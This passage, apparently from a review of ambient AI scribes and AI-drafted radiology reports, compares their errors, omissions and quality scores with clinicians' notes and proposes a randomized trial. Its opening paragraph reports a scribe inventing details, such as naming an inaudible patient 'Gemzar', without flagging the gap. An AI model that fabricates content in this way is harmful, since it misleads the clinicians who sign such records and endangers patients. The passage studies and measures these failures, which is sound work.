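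AI scribes may invent information where a transcriptionist would have left a blank, so the signer gets no warning that anything is missing. When a patient's name was inaudible in one of Fox's consultations, the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The team did not count how often the products marked unknown information instead of inventing it, so the example doesn't show how common this is.

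General labels are a poor substitute for marking specific sentences that may be wrong. In Melbourne, ethical approval required a line at the start and end of every note identifying it as AI-generated, but later readers could not tell from these lines which sentences to doubt. The radiologists in Huang's study had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently, but the study did not test whether the attestation changed how carefully they checked the draft.

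For more specific warnings, *Cross-model disagreement* proposes comparing the output of several speech recognition engines and sending a person the passages on which they disagree. This could catch "Lasix" for "Losec", but not a fabrication that the language model adds later. Language models can also check the finished note, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds them better at checking what a note contains than at detecting what it lacks. A physician who trusts such a checker might look less carefully for omissions, which her own reading is also likely to miss.

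### Could generative drafts leave fewer errors?

Typed and dictated notes also contain errors, so errors in AI drafts don't show that AI scribes make records worse. A physician who types while listening may miss part of the conversation, and physicians in the 2025 survey thought that the scribe reduced such mistakes. In the Boston simulation, typed notes were much shorter than dictated ones, so they may have left more out.

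The usual comparison is also unfair to scribes because auditors of scribe drafts count symptoms that the patient mentioned but the note omits. Auditors of dictated notes never heard the consultation, so Zhou's figures include no equivalent of the 18% omission rate at Davis. Those auditors would probably have found omissions too if they had listened to the visits.

Several studies have compared AI text with clinicians' own text. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists reported the chest X-rays of each of 296 patients, one by editing an AI draft and the other without it. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a larger study of unedited chest X-ray reports. For clinic notes, *Performance, acceptability,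 and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes, each pair written for the same appointment, and Fox and colleagues describe two more comparisons.

| Documents | Did a clinician edit the AI text first? | Result: AI / clinician | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 X-ray reports | Yes, and signed it | No significant difference in accuracy | Huang and colleagues |
| Chest X-ray reports, 296 patients | Yes, before a senior radiologist's review | Quality score 4.36 / 4.12 | Bai and colleagues |
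| Chest X-ray reports, 8,580 ratings of each kind | No | Acceptable 70.5% / 73.3% | *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden* |
| 18 pairs of clinic notes | No | Thoroughness 4.56 / 3.94, accuracy 4.67 / 4.83 | *Performance, acceptability, and impact* |
| Notes in a vendor's comparison | No | Hallucinations 31% / 20% | Fox and colleagues |
| Notes by 11 scribes and 18 people, five cases | No | Clinicians' notes better on every measure | Fox and colleagues |

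AI text did at least as well when a clinician had edited it, but results were mixed or worse when nobody had. This fits the opposing view if clinicians correct the model's mistakes and keep its advantages. However, both studies of edited text come from X-ray reporting, where the signer can look at the images while checking the draft, whereas a physician reviews an ambient note after the consultation is over.

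Most of these studies also scored quality instead of counting errors. The study of 18 pairs of clinic notes used PDQI-9, a rating scale for clinical notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same emergency notes on that scale had a correlation of only 0.07. A physician may write down something she saw but did not say, and a reviewer with only a transcript could mistake it for a hallucination. Some of the hallucinations behind the 20% figure for physicians' own notes may therefore be correct observations.

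A fair test would assign visits at random to an ambient scribe, dictation or typing, and record every visit. Before seeing any note, two clinicians would listen to each recording and list the facts a good note should contain. The physician would confirm on the same day which examinations she had performed. Auditors would check the signed notes against the list and count omissions, false statements and serious errors by the same rules in every group. They should not be told which method produced a note, although they might guess from its style.

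If 5.3% of signed notes in one group had a serious error and the rate in another were half that, such a trial would need about 850 notes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 5.3% comes from drafts, and the rate in signed notes should be lower, so the trial would need even more notes. It would also need many physicians, because notes by the same physician tend to resemble each other.
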